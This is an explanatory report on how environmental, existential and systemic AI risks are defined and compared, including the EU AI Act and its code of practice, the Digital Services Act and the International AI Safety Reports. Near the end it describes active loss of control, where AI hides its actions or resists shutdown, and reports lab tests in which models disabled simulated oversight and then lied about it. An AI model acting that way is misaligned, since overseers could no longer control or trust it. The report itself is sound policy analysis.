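# Environmental, existential and systemic risks from AI: how they are defined, compared and prioritised

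## What the three terms mean and why they overlap

Laws, scientific reports and expert surveys group the possible harms of artificial intelligence (AI) into categories. Three of the broadest are environmental, existential and systemic risk. Environmental risk covers damage to the climate, water, land, materials and living things. Existential risk covers human extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Systemic risk covers harm that arises from interactions within a system, such as a banking network or an economy, and spreads through it. The categories overlap, so a writer who treats them as competing alternatives can easily count the same danger twice.

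All three terms build on the ordinary notion of risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The report distinguishes risk from a hazard, which is any event or activity that could cause harm. If running a gas turbine beside a housing estate is the hazard, the risk combines the chance that its exhaust makes residents ill with how ill they would become. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths. Few people would treat the two as equivalent, though. Some care more about the enormous loss, and others doubt that anyone can estimate a one-in-a-million chance.

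### Existential and catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave an early and influential definition, under which a risk is existential if its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail" that life's potential. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade, as an endurable global risk rather than an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover. He granted that either might be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

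*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) divides existential catastrophes into three forms: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form. A dictatorship that used AI to make itself impossible to remove could be an existential catastrophe of the third form, even if most of its subjects survived.

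*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a narrower definition, understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction, because public argument about AI mostly concerns extinction. The philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a reason for caution in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, where she points out that humanity will die out at some point whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe must lie in dying out too early. The narrower definition also gives less weight to collapse and dystopia, which are the likelier endpoints for slow damage, including accumulative existential risk, where many smaller harms build up and interact.

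Both philosophers' definitions centre on humanity. Convergence Analysis's *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord as saying that this focus is not meant to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals. Even so, whether an environmental disaster counts as existential depends on its effect on the long-term future. The loss of a rainforest would be a grave environmental harm but, on its own, nowhere near an existential one.

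"Catastrophic risk" usually means the level below existential risk, very large harm from which recovery may be possible, but definitions set different thresholds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly 10% of the world's population affected, currently more than 800 million people, with recovery still possible. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of sufficient harm. Chin also treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, whereas Grey and Segerie treat the two as neighbouring levels. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, attaches legal duties to "catastrophic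 risk", a category with no direct counterpart in the European Union's rules.

People in the public debate often use the terms even more loosely. Swoboda and colleagues note that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns of extreme dangers from AI, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article. They say that critics of such warnings do the same. A probability given for "catastrophic AI risk" means little unless its author states how much harm counts as catastrophic.

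### Systemic risk, from banks to AI

Systemic risk began as a term in finance. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, defined it in 1994 as the risk that one participant's failure to pay makes others default in turn, "with a chain reaction leading to broader financial difficulties". Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, quote that definition and explain the mechanism. Bank A defaults on a payment to Bank B. If the loss exceeds the capital B holds to absorb losses, B fails too and defaults on Bank C. The chain stops at the first bank with enough capital to cover its loss.

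So connections alone do not bring a system down. When the Continental Illinois Bank failed in 1984, nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent to it. The US government's deposit insurer protected every creditor, but congressional staff worked out what would have happened without that protection. If creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, 27 banks would have lost more than their capital, but none would have at ten cents, which was more than twice the actual loss.

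Kaufman and Scott think the common shock is more frequent than the chain reaction. In a common shock, one bank fails and depositors pull their money out of every bank that looks similar, even if it had no dealings with the failed one. Economists also use "systemic" more loosely for any shock large enough to hit the whole economy at once.

*Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009), which the IMF, BIS and FSB wrote for the G20 governments after the 2008 financial crisis, gave financial authorities a definition of systemic risk they could apply. It defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the wider economy. Its criteria for a systemically important institution are size, how easily others could replace its services, and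 how closely it is connected to the rest of the system. Here too, a very large harm can fall outside the category, in this case because of how it happens. A fall in house prices that leaves millions of people poorer does not count unless it also disrupts a financial service.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" from banking regulation into European digital law. It draws four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems: the scale of the harm, collective damage that exceeds the sum of individual injuries, possible irreversibility, and complexity that lets failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. Its AI examples resemble risks in banking. If hundreds of products run on one language model, a bias in that model appears in hiring, lending and content moderation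 at the same time. This resembles a common shock, because the failure does not have to spread from one product to another. Trading firms whose models learned from similar data may all sell together and deepen a market fall.

A banking crisis spreads through the financial system and damages it, but writers on AI often use "systemic risk" more broadly, to mean harm that comes about through changes in society. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for risks that arise from how AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Mass unemployment, one of the systemic risks that Grey and Segerie list, could happen without a cascade of failures if every firm bought software that worked as intended. The EU AI Act's legal definition, by contrast, ties the term to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

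In a 2025 call for experts to study the subject, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe wrote that systemic risk still lacked a generally recognised definition. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), a study with the same title as the call, points out that a systemic risk always belongs to a particular domain or to overlapping ones. Anyone who calls an AI risk systemic should be able to name the system and explain how the harm spreads through it.

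### Environmental risk

AI's most visible environmental impact is its direct footprint, meaning the energy, water, land, materials and emissions involved in building and running it. This includes making the chips, powering and cooling data centres (the buildings that house the computers), and disposing of old hardware. Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*, call these first-order impacts and distinguish them from the effects of using AI. Second-order impacts come from a particular application and can help or harm the environment. For example, similar techniques can help a factory use less energy or help an oil company find more oil. Third-order impacts come from wider shifts in prices, habits and economic structure.

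Oil and gas production shows why the indirect effects matter. Kunkel and colleagues cite an industry analysis suggesting that AI and digital tools can cut the cost of finding and extracting oil and gas by 10–20%. Cheaper extraction can raise demand and slow the move away from fossil fuels, and measurements of data centres' electricity use would not include the extra emissions.

Economists call this kind of response a rebound: something becomes cheaper or more efficient, people use more of it, and the extra use eats into the saving. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) puts the whole account into one subtraction:

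net benefit = resources and emissions avoided − footprint of the added computing − rebound

Suppose route-planning software saves a delivery company 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and running the software emits 5 tonnes. Delivery becomes cheaper, so customers order more, which adds 60 tonnes. The net saving is 35 tonnes. If the extra orders had added 100 tonnes, the software would have raised emissions by 5 tonnes.

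The same arithmetic applies to AI's own efficiency. Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year. If nothing else changed, total energy for those prompts would fall only if their number grew less than 33-fold. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's figure and concludes that use has grown faster than efficiency, so total emissions have risen. Its data, however, cover data centres in general as well as AI.

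The less direct an environmental effect is, the harder it is to measure. An operator can meter electricity, but estimating a rebound requires estimating what people would have done without AI, which can't be measured directly. Some of the indirect harm also qualifies as systemic risk. A German *Expert Assessment* (2025) uses "systemic environmental risks" for large-scale harm that comes less from the direct footprint than from such interactions.

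### Three questions about one event

"Environmental" describes what is harmed, "existential" and "catastrophic" describe how severe the harm is, and "systemic" describes how it arises and spreads. Grey and Segerie classify risks both by cause, where "systemic" is a category, and by severity, where "existential" is one. Many lists mix these criteria. Chin's six catastrophic risks, for example, include environmental risk, which is defined by what is harmed, and cyber offence, which is defined by how the harm is done.

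| Event | Environmental? | Existential? | Systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid build-out of fossil-powered data centres | Yes | Only with further steps | Yes, if the build-out reshapes energy systems |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Not mainly | Possibly | Not in origin, but possibly in its spread |
| Discriminatory hiring tool | No | No | Only if many employers rely on it |

Several companies are racing to expand their data centres, but connections to the electricity grid take years, so the companies install gas turbines on site. The turbines pollute the local air and add to global warming, so the harm is environmental, and it also affects people. Its severity depends on which effects are considered. Breathing problems in the nearest town are a local harm, while the emissions add to warming that could become catastrophic, with AI as one contributor among many. Calling the expansion an existential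 risk requires arguing further that warming could permanently wreck humanity's prospects and that these emissions make a real difference to whether it does.

A turbine burning gas causes harm directly, but the risk becomes systemic when companies and utilities respond to one another. One company builds because its rivals are building, utilities postpone closing old coal plants to meet the demand, and long supply contracts keep gas in use after the competition to build has ended. Hacker and colleagues add a feedback loop, in which a hotter planet needs more cooling and so more energy. They count AI's environmental harm as systemic on all four of their criteria. A stricter reader who uses the banking definition would want evidence that the loops are strong enough to matter.

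In the pandemic example, someone uses an AI model to help create a pathogen and releases it. If millions die, the event is catastrophic by Chin's threshold, and it is existential if humanity dies out or the survivors can never rebuild. Chin classes the route as linear, running from a capable model through a malicious user to a release and mass deaths. The *International AI Safety Report* defines systemic risks by where they come from, and under that definition this is not one. But the disease then spreads from person to person, hospitals fill, and supply chains fail as workers fall ill, which a banker would recognise as contagion. Whether the risk counts as systemic therefore depends on whether the term refers to the origin of the harm or its spread.

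A hiring tool that wrongly marks down women's applications at one company harms the applicants, and Grey and Segerie place such bias among individual and local risks. If most large employers licensed the same model, a woman it marked down at one firm could be marked down at the next, and the harm could become systemic by Hacker and colleagues' criteria. It would still be nowhere near existential. The tool differs from the pandemic in probability, which none of the three labels indicates. Biased tools are already in use, while experts dispute how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is.

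That difference lies behind the distraction argument, the claim that talk of existential risk from AI takes attention, political effort or money away from present-day harms such as discrimination, fraud, job loss and local pollution. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *El País* in 2024 that dwelling on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version in which such talk feeds hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies frame public debate around the future, and steers legislation towards systems that do not yet exist. Talk of existential risk could divert public concern, political attention, or money and talent. People who hear about extinction may worry less about a biased hiring tool, legislators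 and officials may spend their limited time on hypothetical systems, and funders and researchers may choose one set of problems over the other. Any one of these could happen without the others. Voters might stay just as worried about discrimination while research grants moved elsewhere, and an opinion survey would not detect the change.

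## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives "systemic risk" its own legal meaning. Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for, so it regulates a tool that screens job applicants more strictly than a spam filter. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The chapter's strictest duties apply to companies that supply models "with systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The definition of the term therefore determines which dangers an AI company has to look for before it releases its most capable models.

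### The definition, clause by clause

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic only if it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", has "a significant impact on the Union market", and can spread "at scale across the value chain".

The word "specific" is the hardest to interpret. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues argue that almost nothing would qualify if a whole category of risk had to be new with the most advanced models, since older models already help people with cyberattacks and disinformation. If a capability only had to be present in the most advanced models, ordinary text generation would count, and so would a much wider range of harms. They conclude, somewhat reluctantly, that the law requires a level of risk between these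 two readings, one that is markedly higher with the most advanced models than with the rest.

Suppose an older model raises an attacker's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 2%, and a new one raises it to 10%. The difference between the models makes the risk specific to the new one. If both models raised the chance to 10%, the risk would fall outside the definition, although the new model would be just as dangerous.

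Hacker and colleagues cite a study that found invented content in 40% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. Oddly, the lower rate for GPT-4 makes chatbots' false statements look less specific to advanced models, even if people trust those models' mistakes more. When a better model appears, an older one can also drop out of the category, even though its developer has changed nothing and people still use it.

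The impact on the Union market can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, to public security, or to society more widely. That list omits the environment, so anyone who wants to include environmental harm has to link it to one of the listed interests. If impact on the "Union market" means only economic loss, the harm must also cause such loss. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the EU's market includes the rights and rules that constitute it. Discrimination can qualify even on the narrow reading, because biased hiring keeps employers from finding the best workers and biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital.

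The value chain runs from the model's developer to the firms that build products on the model and then to their customers. A bias in the model can pass along the whole chain, but a data centre's emissions enter the atmosphere wherever its power is generated and are not passed on through products. Hacker and colleagues nevertheless argue that environmental damage qualifies as a systemic risk under the Act, because larger models typically need more computing and water, "reasoning" models use more energy on each answer, and climate damage hurts the European economy. These points support the first two conditions better than the third, which concerns spread along the value chain.

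The Act thus defines systemic risk by the capabilities of single models, whereas risk research defines it by interactions within a system. If every bank in Europe priced its loans with the same mediocre model, a financial regulator could call that a systemic risk, but it might not meet the definition in Article 3(65). Other critics add that the definition overlooks emergent, society-wide effects. Part of the older meaning remains in recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, which mentions an event that sets off a chain reaction through a whole city or sector.

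### How a model is classified

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would reach that total in about twelve days. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and can argue that the model is an exception.

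The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, its training data, its results on benchmark tests and its number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact because of its reach.

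Training computation is easy to count, but it is a rough guide to danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that the threshold can cover a large model that few people use and exclude a smaller one that runs inside critical infrastructure. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, but in July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. Their statement appears on *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website where Alexander Zacherl, one of the drafters, reproduces the code's final text.

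Every supplier of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Article 55 also requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. A company that signs the code's safety chapter also promises to release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and to send its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, before release. Companies may show compliance with the Act in other ways, and following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

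### Discrimination and environmental harm in the drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and hundreds of people from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on their drafts. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 (CSIS, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*), and the second and third followed on 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Each version had a core list of risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic.

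| Version | Core list | Discrimination | Environmental harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six risks | On the core list | Not on the core list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five risks | On the core list | Among additional risks to consider |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four risks | Among other risks for potential consideration | Among other risks for potential consideration |
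| Final code, July 2025 | Four risks | An example to draw on when looking for further risks | An example to draw on when looking for further risks |

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed five core risks, which were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. It described how a model could pass on discriminatory patterns to many products built on it, which is similar to Hacker and colleagues' shared-model example. The environment appeared in a catch-all line at the end of the additional risks, alongside economic stability and animal welfare. Signatories had to consider these additional risks when looking for further systemic risks.

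The drafters also published their criteria. Some concerned the harm itself, such as how fast it could arrive and whether it could be reversed. Others were practical and required that major international frameworks recognise the risk and that a model's developer be able to assess it. These practical criteria favour risks that a developer can test for. Before release, a developer can check whether a model helps a novice plan a cyberattack, but it is much harder to check whether a lender will use the model unfairly or how new data centres will affect the electricity supply.

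The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the core list to four risks. It moved discrimination to a second list, of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which placed discrimination under fundamental rights and risk to the environment under society as a whole. The drafters said they had narrowed the core list to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the dropped risks serious, but thought other parts of the Act and other EU laws dealt with them better.

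Opponents of the change sometimes overstated it. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by a digital-rights group, claims that the draft omitted environmental risks altogether. They were on the second list and had never been on the core list, whereas discrimination had been on the core list and was removed.

The final code of 10 July 2025 kept the four core risks, which Appendix 1.4 calls "specified systemic risks":

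- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks cover attacks and accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control covers situations in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model enables.
- Harmful manipulation covers persuasion or deception aimed at large populations or at powerful decision-makers.

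Appendix 1.1 sets out five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It gives non-discrimination and the environment as examples within them. The drafters dropped the March wording "for potential consideration", and signatories now promise to draw on the examples when they list possible systemic risks. This commitment is firmer, but still much weaker than including the examples among the four specified systemic risks.

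### What a company must do about a risk outside the four

A signatory treats the four specified risks as systemic from the start. For other risks, it first lists those its model could pose, using the five broad types, past incidents and information from the AI Office. To decide whether each one is systemic, it checks for what the code calls essential characteristics, which restate the three conditions in Article 3(65). It also considers other features, such as whether the harm would spread quickly, set off further harms or be hard to undo.

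If a company judges that another risk is systemic, nearly the same duties apply as for the four. The company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must define risk levels for the four by what the model can do, but for other risks it may use another measure if capability levels don't suit. For example, a company that judged its model's emissions a systemic risk could set a limit in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

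If the answer is no, the systemic-risk process ends for that risk. A company could put the environment on its initial list, conclude that data-centre emissions are not specific to its most capable models, and assess them no further. It would still have to explain in its report to the AI Office how it had identified the risks, so the office could question its reasoning. Hacker and colleagues doubt that companies or the office will spend much time on risks that are identified this way.

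The rules on incidents do cover environmental harm. If a model contributes to serious harm to the environment, a signatory must report it within 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, the same limit as for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI agent that poisoned a river by opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant could trigger the environmental rule, but steady emissions from a data centre working as intended hardly count as an incident.

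### Energy use

The Act deals with energy separately from systemic risk. Article 53 and Annex XI require suppliers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption, which they may estimate from the computing used if they have not measured it. The duty applies whether or not a model poses a systemic risk, but some open-source models are exempt as long as they do not pose one. The code's documentation form covers energy and computing for both training and use, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

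The Act requires companies to record a model's energy consumption but does not limit it. Companies must give the figures to the AI Office on request, and the code only encourages them to consider publishing what they document. Annex XI covers only part of the direct footprint because it omits water, land and chip manufacturing. It also omits indirect economic effects, such as AI making oil extraction cheaper.

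Two other provisions could lead to stronger measures, though neither obliges developers to use less energy. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for work on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, and Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct on reducing AI's environmental impact.

### The letter to Virkkunen and the case for a short list

In March 2025, after the third draft came out, eight politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states. The others came from conservative, social democratic, liberal and Green parties. They complained that the draft had made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to fundamental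 rights and democracy, which "was never the intention" of the deal they had struck. They called this dangerous and undemocratic, and asked Virkkunen to reject the code if the final version did not correct it.

The signatories argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models fall under the strict rules with the test for which risks must be assessed. In their reading of the Act, a model's capabilities or reach determines whether those rules apply, and once they do, its supplier must assess every kind of systemic risk the Act names, including risks that older models share.

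The wording of Article 3(65) counts against the letter's argument, because "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk itself. Recital 110 supports the argument, since it lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that need attention and does not present them as optional. The recital does not mention the environment, and the letter mentions environmental protection only when it quotes the Act's general purpose. The case for including discrimination in the core list was therefore much stronger than the case for including environmental harm.

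According to the Center for Democracy & Technology, the third draft required companies to consider the other risks where they were reasonably foreseeable, so "entirely voluntary" was also a little too strong. Companies had to take these risks further only if they found them specific to high-impact capabilities. The group objects that this gave companies a reason to stop early.

The short list has serious arguments in its favour. The drafters could not change the legal definition they had to work within. Broad social risks are hard to assess from inside an AI laboratory, and Hacker and colleagues note that including them would have made compliance costs harder to predict. A company with few specialists may also do better work on four well-defined dangers than on fifteen vague ones. Some of the specified risks could do enormous damage quickly, and few other laws require anyone to test a model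 for them before release, whereas discrimination and privacy already have their own laws.

The weak point in that argument is that the other laws may leave gaps. A software firm might, for example, build a hiring tool on a large general-purpose model. Hiring is a high-risk use under the Act, so the firm must manage risks to applicants' rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own tool or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias lies in the underlying model, the firm may be unable to remove it. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that the draft code did not even require the model's developer to tell the firm how it had checked its data for bias. Many other products built on the same model would not count as high-risk, so the duty to manage these risks would not apply to them.

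The evidence is mixed on whether discrimination passes the "specific" test. The Center for Democracy & Technology cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Hacker and colleagues review a wider set of studies. Some find that larger models show less open bias when suitably trained, while others find that hidden bias grows with size. Hacker and colleagues conclude that discrimination still qualifies, partly because more people use the most advanced models. However, this argument concerns the models' reach and gives less support to the claim that the risk is specific to their capabilities.

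The dispute bears on the distraction argument because the risks that stayed on the core list are mostly ones that worry writers on extreme dangers from AI. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, objected to that selection in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the third draft. It welcomed a plan for regular updates so that companies could concentrate on more immediate concerns. Hacker and colleagues also describe a conflict during the negotiations between attention to extreme risks and attention to current harms to rights. The drafters did remove discrimination from the core list and keep loss of control, but they gave a legal reason for the change. The list is also a poor measure of the EU's overall effort because it leaves out what Europe does about discrimination under other laws.

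### The same term in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk", but in a different sense from the AI Act. Its systemic-risk duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The DSA does not define the term, but Article 34 lists what these companies must assess: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and effects on public health, minors and gender-based violence.

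That list names non-discrimination as one of the fundamental rights. A large platform must therefore assess whether its system for showing job advertisements disadvantages women, however old or simple the software is. The DSA does not require a risk to be specific to the most advanced technology or to affect the Union market. For these reasons, Hacker and colleagues think it handles systemic risk better than the AI Act. They add that the DSA is concerned with harm that passes between users of a platform, while the AI Act is concerned with harm that passes from a model into the products built on it.

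Both laws treat the environment in much the same way. The DSA does not name it, but some legal scholars argue that it is covered through health and fundamental rights.

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) overlap when a platform builds in an AI model. Hacker and colleagues give the example of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which produced sexualised images of people without their consent that then spread on the platform. Assessing either the model or the platform alone would understate the harm. Recital 118 of the AI Act leans towards a single assessment by presuming that a very large platform which meets its DSA duties has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover.

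### A longer list from the academic literature

A week after the first draft of the code, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) published a much longer list of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They searched three academic databases for work on AI that used terms such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal harm". They began with 1,781 documents. Three reviewers independently screened the titles and abstracts, settled disagreements by discussion, and kept 86. The team used these to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of those risks.

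The categories are control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. Environmental harm and loss of control appear in the same alphabetical list. The code's four specified risks correspond roughly to five of the categories (control, security, warfare, information and democracy). The other eight categories have no clear counterpart among the four risks.

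Uuk and colleagues adopted the Act's definition, but in practice they took "systemic" to mean large-scale harm to societies or economies and did not ask whether each risk was specific to the most advanced models. This broader test explains most of the gap between their 13 categories and the code's four, so their longer list is weak evidence that the code's drafters misread the law. They also found that the literature tends to describe these risks as cumulative and as having several sources, which fits poorly with a law about the capabilities of one model at a time.

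The taxonomy also doesn't rank the risks. It was compiled to record what scholars had written, without an assessment of how plausible any of it was, and this first version was based on a rapid reading of the documents. A category could enter the list because many people had published on it or because the search terms favoured it. The categories also overlap. Large-scale pollution that regulators failed to stop could belong under "environment", "irreversible change" and "governance". The list is useful for checking whether a regulator has overlooked a risk, but it can't show which risks deserve the most attention.

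### Enforcement and amendments

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were set to begin a year later. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

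In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Hacker and colleagues report that when an AI model is built into a very large platform or search engine, the proposal would leave advance investigations of the combined system to the Commission's DSA staff alone. That would avoid duplicate investigations, but how a model's risks are handled would then depend on how well a team set up to supervise platforms understands models.

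In a paper presented in June 2026, Hacker and colleagues were still asking lawmakers to change the Act's definition of systemic risk. They want to remove the condition about the Union market and the link to the most advanced models, while allowing the strict duties to apply only above a stated threshold. A small model could then legally count as posing a systemic risk even if its developer had no special duties. The code is easier to change than the Act. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years, which would put the first review in summer 2027.

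## The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026

Unlike the EU's lists of risks, the International AI Safety Reports create no legal duties. Governments began the series to get a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to manage it. The countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support it in November 2023, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings from 75 experts. The first full report, by 96 experts, was *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026.

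Governments and international organisations, including the EU and the UN, nominate an advisory panel. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The writers decide the reports' content and do not recommend policies. The United States had a member on the 2025 panel, but the 2026 report does not name it among the nominating countries.

### Categories based on how harm arises

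All three editions sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Malfunctions are cases in which AI fails or behaves in harmful ways that its users did not intend. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Both full reports note that the EU AI Act uses this last term differently.

| Category | January 2025 | February 2026 |
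|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour markets; human autonomy |

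A blackout could fall under any of the three headings. A hacker might use a model to break into the grid operator's computers, which would be malicious use. An AI agent that balances supply and demand might make a mistake, which would be a malfunction. Or dozens of utilities might rely on one model with the same flaw, which the 2025 report would class as a systemic risk. The 2026 report acknowledges that risks can cut across the categories.

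This scheme does not sort risks by how bad the outcome is, so neither full report has an "existential" category. Voice-cloning scams and engineered pandemics, for example, both count as malicious use. The reports discuss severity separately for each risk.

### Where loss of control sits

Both reports classify loss of control, the danger people most often link to human extinction, as a malfunction, along with chatbots inventing facts. They define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They note that some experts find outcomes as severe as "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity" credible, while others think loss of control is implausible.

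The 2025 report stresses that losing control of AI need not end in catastrophe, just as computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. At the time, researchers had described only in broad terms how loss of control could lead to catastrophe. Catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, for example through malicious use or the failure of a model that many critical sectors depend on. The report's possible existential risks therefore fall under all three of its risk categories.

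The label "malfunction" fits some of these scenarios better than others. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines oversight, for example by hiding what it is doing or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions and stop checking them because they trust the system, cannot follow its reasoning or fear falling behind competitors. This can happen without any malfunction. The 2025 report covers both versions in one section but concentrates on the active one. The 2026 report limits that section to active loss of control and moves part of the passive version to human autonomy, under systemic risks. Someone might also deliberately instruct an AI system to resist control. Both reports discuss this under malfunctions, although it can look more like malicious use.

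The International AI Safety Report 2026, which used evidence from before December 2025, judged that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to cause such scenarios. In laboratory tests, however, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about doing so.

### What the 2025 report found about the environment

The 2025 report gave environmental risks about eleven pages, more than any other single risk and one page more than loss of control. It called general-purpose AI a "moderate but rapidly growing contributor" to global environmental impacts.

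The description "moderate" is based on two estimates. Data centres and data networks together caused about 1% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI accounted for 10–28% of the energy that data centres used. Multiplying the two puts AI's share of energy-related emissions at 0.1–0.28%. This calculation is rough because the 1% figure is for 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and because it assumes that AI's share of network emissions is the same as its share of data-centre energy. The result also depends on where the electricity comes from. In the United States, data centres' electricity was almost 50% more carbon-intensive than the national average.

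The evidence for "rapidly growing" is stronger. The energy needed for each unit of computation was falling by about 26% a year, but the computing used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If both trends continued, the energy for the largest training runs would roughly triple every year (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Training was also the smaller part of the total. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that running models for users took 60–70% of the energy for their AI work. The report warned that greater efficiency might even speed up the growth because of the rebound effect.

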